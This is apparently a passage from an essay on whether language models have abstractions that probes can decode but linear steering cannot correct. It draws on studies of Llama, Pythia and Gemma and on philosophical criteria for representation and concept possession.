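Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions for "overthinking", where a model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in another long attempt. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type.

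Liu tried 29 versions of linear steering, most of them on a test set of 1,273 questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. In the versions Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of answers, but it broke at least as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. Pushing along the general direction from wrong answers to right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Liu suggests that the signal shares directions with processing required for the task, so editing one disturbs the other.

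This signal is also a poor candidate for an unused abstraction. It indicates what kind of mistake the model is making, but evidence that an answer is probably wrong doesn't identify which of the other options is right. Liu put such signals to better use by withholding answers that a probe rates as unreliable.

### When steering works

Steering can work in Pythia. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models lists that paired names with words, such as "lock: balance", followed by filler and a question about one name. When the probe and the model disagreed, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered the hidden state away from the model's word and towards the probe's. The steering vector was half as long as the hidden state, so the steering was probably far stronger than Xun's.

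At the end of training, this push repaired 174 of 271 errors in the model with 1.4 billion weights. A random push of the same size repaired 21. Accuracy on all questions rose from 32% to 75%, so the repairs weren't offset by new errors. At step 1,000, the same method had repaired only 3 of 324 errors.

Steering can fail even when a model has an abstraction, and its success doesn't prove that the model has one. At step 8,000, pushing towards the probe's word repaired 56 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the correct word, which the researchers knew, repaired 239. The two pushes were identical whenever the probe was right, so at least 183 of the 239 repairs were on questions where the probe had picked the wrong word. On those questions, the push may have given the model an answer it didn't have.

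### Why steering might fail

One explanation is that the model reads the property along a different direction from the probe. Liu's results show that quite different directions can classify the same property about equally well. The probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 to 0.54 with the directions between average hidden states, yet both sorted errors into three types with about 51% accuracy.

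The model might also use the signal nonlinearly, so that no fixed direction has the right effect on every question. In Xun's small model, a linear probe distinguished different kinds of world with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74, while a small neural network reached 0.962. Liu trained a nonlinear edit that raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. The gain is small and followed many failed attempts with other methods, but this explanation does predict an improvement.

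A signal in a model's hidden states may be a by-product of other processing. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on a pattern in human gambling and investing. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. A direction in the model's hidden states distinguished settled from open outcomes in 91% of new pairs of prompts. But when they steered the model along this direction on 648 prompts, the median change in its bets was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose slightly whether they steered toward open or settled outcomes.

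Gemma's bets had no right answer. The 25 models that Walsh and Barkett tested by prompting alone did not reliably show the human pattern, so there was little reason to expect Gemma's bets to depend on whether a loss was settled. A model can represent this distinction because it helps to predict text, even if it is of no use when the model picks a number. Walsh and Barkett steered only one layer, so they may also have missed a place where the distinction affects the bets.

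Finally, the later layers may never have learned to use the signal. The small two-hop models are the best example, because they represented the bridge entity but their later layers had not learned to look up an isolated fact about it.

These explanations predict different results from further tests:

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads another direction | Choose directions by their effect on the answer, and compare them with copying the whole state | Another direction works about as well as the whole state |
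| The model reads the signal nonlinearly | Compare the best linear edit with a nonlinear edit and a whole-state copy | Only the linear edit falls short |
| The signal is a by-product | Change the property while keeping fixed whatever usually accompanies it | The probe fails, or changing the signal affects no task that depends on the property |
| Later layers never learned to use it | Freeze the layers that produce the signal and briefly train the later ones | The model soon uses it, even on cases left out of the training |

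The training test needs a control because training could teach the model the whole task from scratch. Researchers could erase the signal and repeat the test. If the model learned just as quickly, the signal did not help it learn.

### The argument that unused signals don't count

Suppose that later layers really do ignore a signal. Some philosophers would say that the model then has no representation of the property at all. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property:

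- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform a task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the error only if that state causes the rest of the model to process the word as a verb. If the state has no effect on later processing, it is hard to see what would make it a mistake about "waltzes". Such a state therefore seems to fail the misrepresentation criterion as well as the use criterion.

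The argument against possession has three premises:

1. A state represents a property only if the system uses the information that the state carries about it.
2. To have an abstraction, a model must have a state that represents it.
3. A model doesn't use the information in an inert signal.

It follows that an inert signal, one the model never uses, is not an abstraction the model has. If so, "inert representation" is a contradiction, and "it has the abstraction but doesn't use it" can't describe such a signal.

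Premise 1 goes further than Harding, who offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict requirements. There is also a long tradition of explaining representation by information alone, and on that view a signal that the model does not use can still be a representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire, and says a successful probe is evidence that a model carries information in a similar way.

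Information is easy to find in a hidden state, so finding it does not show that the model uses it. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nobody using the map to get around would say that it represents the ink. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes between the ways in which a medium can vary and the ways to which the operations on it are sensitive. A hidden state can vary in thousands of ways, and a probe may still read one of them when no later step is sensitive to it. In that case the model does not use the information, just as a driver does not use the map's information about ink.

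The need for a misrepresentation criterion is more doubtful. A failure need not come from a false representation, since a driver with an accurate map can still get lost by holding it upside down. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions for a model to have beliefs and treats the criterion as redundant for that purpose. The argument against possession doesn't need the criterion either, because premise 1 is only about use.

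Premise 3 is the weakest. A signal is inert only relative to a task, and Harding's use criterion is also relative to a task. The experiments show at most that a model doesn't use a signal on the tested questions. *Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to single tasks, because a map of Toronto should help explain every journey across the city, not just one. The conclusion requires showing that the model doesn't use the signal on any task where it would matter, which none of these studies attempted.

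### A stricter test for having a concept

Having a concept may require more than having a representation. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that John is sad. If they can't, they have not grasped "John" and "sad" as separate ideas that recur in different thoughts.

Applied to the running example, a model that can use Lennon to answer where he was born, and can use "spouse of" for McCartney, should be able to put "spouse of" together with Lennon. This is similar to asking that a representation be flexibly deployable. It leads to a second argument:

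1. Having a concept requires being able to combine it with the other concepts one has.
2. A model with an inert signal can't combine it with the concepts that the question needs.
3. So the model doesn't have the concept.

This argument would rule out more cases than the first. A signal that helps with only one kind of question passes the test of use but may fail the test of generality. The two-hop models that could use a bridge entity only with practised second facts would also fail the test of generality.

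But a wrong answer is evidence only that the model *didn't* combine the concepts, and premise 2 is that it *can't*. Evans required an ability to have certain thoughts, which is compatible with getting some of them wrong. People who understand both "John" and "sad" still make mistakes about whether John is sad.

### Interference can hide a capacity

Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. It also helps separate what a model can't do from what it didn't do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three things that can keep a competent model from performing well: irrelevant task demands, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process inside the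 model.

Their best example of interference comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers found that a model could have a general mechanism for these sums but do badly on new ones because memorised answers interfered. Its performance on new sums improved once further training removed the memorised answers. At the intermediate stage, the test scores alone would have suggested that the model had learned nothing general.

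Other failures disappear under fairer conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. The models did as well as people or better when a later study gave them a few examples.

If interference explains an inert signal, premise 2 of the argument from generality is false, because the model is able to combine the concepts but the interference prevents it from doing so. The argument from use is also weakened, since the model would probably use the signal on questions where nothing interferes. Liu's medical questions are a simple case of hidden competence, because by definition the model answered each overthinking question correctly in most attempts. This is evidence about the model's ability to answer, but not about the signal that Liu's probe detected.

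### Can this reply excuse any failure?

If every wrong answer might be due to interference, no result could count against a model's competence. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. One group of researchers took models' poor scores as evidence that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the puzzles require counting places in the alphabet, which the models do badly, and that counting is not part of analogy. But a model that can't find the next letter in a new alphabet can't carry out the relation the puzzle is about. If researchers can decide after seeing the results which parts of a task are irrelevant, they can defend almost any claim of competence.

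The reply therefore needs limits. *Deflating Deflationism* treats the question as a search for the best explanation, so we may keep attributing an ability after a failure only if something else explains the failure better than the absence of the ability does. Millière and Rathkopf add that a demand is irrelevant only if it is conceptually independent of the ability, and they recommend looking inside the model to check that the supposed cause of the failure is there.

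A claim of interference should name the interfering process and predict that removing it will improve the answers. The removal must not give the model information it lacked. Removing memorised sums passes this test because it adds nothing about how to add. Pushing a hidden state towards the word "balance" fails because the push itself contains the answer.

Researchers should hold people and models to the same standards. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of dismissing people's slips as performance errors while expecting near-perfect scores from models. If researchers accept interference as an explanation for people's errors, they should accept it for models' errors on the same evidence.

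The reply also doesn't apply if later layers never learned to use a signal, because there is then no hidden ability to interfere with. A model might have a state that reliably tracks the property, which is half of what the question requires, without having learned to use it. More favourable conditions wouldn't help such a model, but further training might.

### Possession as a matter of degree

In such cases, we could say that a model has an abstraction to the extent that it can use it, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict that fits badly. We could measure this by the range of tasks on which the representation affects the answer in the right way. A signal that the model uses on no task would be at the bottom of the scale, and an abstraction that satisfies Evans's constraint would be at the top.

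This approach requires observing a model's behaviour in varied situations. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes are too coarse to identify states such as beliefs. For example, a person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and the difference shows only when the stakes or the evidence change. Similarly, a probe might detect a property equally well in two models even though one can use the property in ten ways and the other cannot use it at all.

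The range of tasks has to cover different uses of the abstraction. Thirty rewordings of one question test whether a representation is stable, but reveal little about whether the model can combine it with anything new. Researchers would also have to choose which tasks to include, and two reasonable lists could rank the same models differently. A profile of what a model can and can't do with an abstraction is therefore more informative than a single score.

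In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, the abstraction is the link between a name and the word paired with it, which the model has to form anew for each random list. On one set of 400 questions with six pairs each, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights answered 17.5% correctly at training step 1,000, about the same as guessing among the six words. A probe found the right word for 23% of the questions the model got wrong. There is little sign that the model had the link at all at that stage.

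By the end of training, the model answered 32% of questions correctly, and the probe found the right word in 83% of the errors. The link also had some influence when the answer was wrong. The model gave the correct word at least a one-in-six probability in 31% of its errors, up from 14% at step 1,000. In a separate test on late errors, a decoder given only the scores of the possible words did about as well as one given the final hidden state, so the last step before the output didn't seem to discard the information.

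Judged by how many ways it can use the link between a name and its word, Pythia has the link to a small degree. It can use the link for one kind of question, which it answers correctly a third of the time, and it often represents the link without answering correctly. On a yes-or-no view, a researcher would have to decide whether this counts as having the link. Gemma 3 27B did much better with family relations, where changing one person's place in the family changed its answers to several later questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha asked Pythia only for the word that went with a name. Asking which name goes with "balance", or whether two names share the same word, would show whether Pythia can use the link in other ways.
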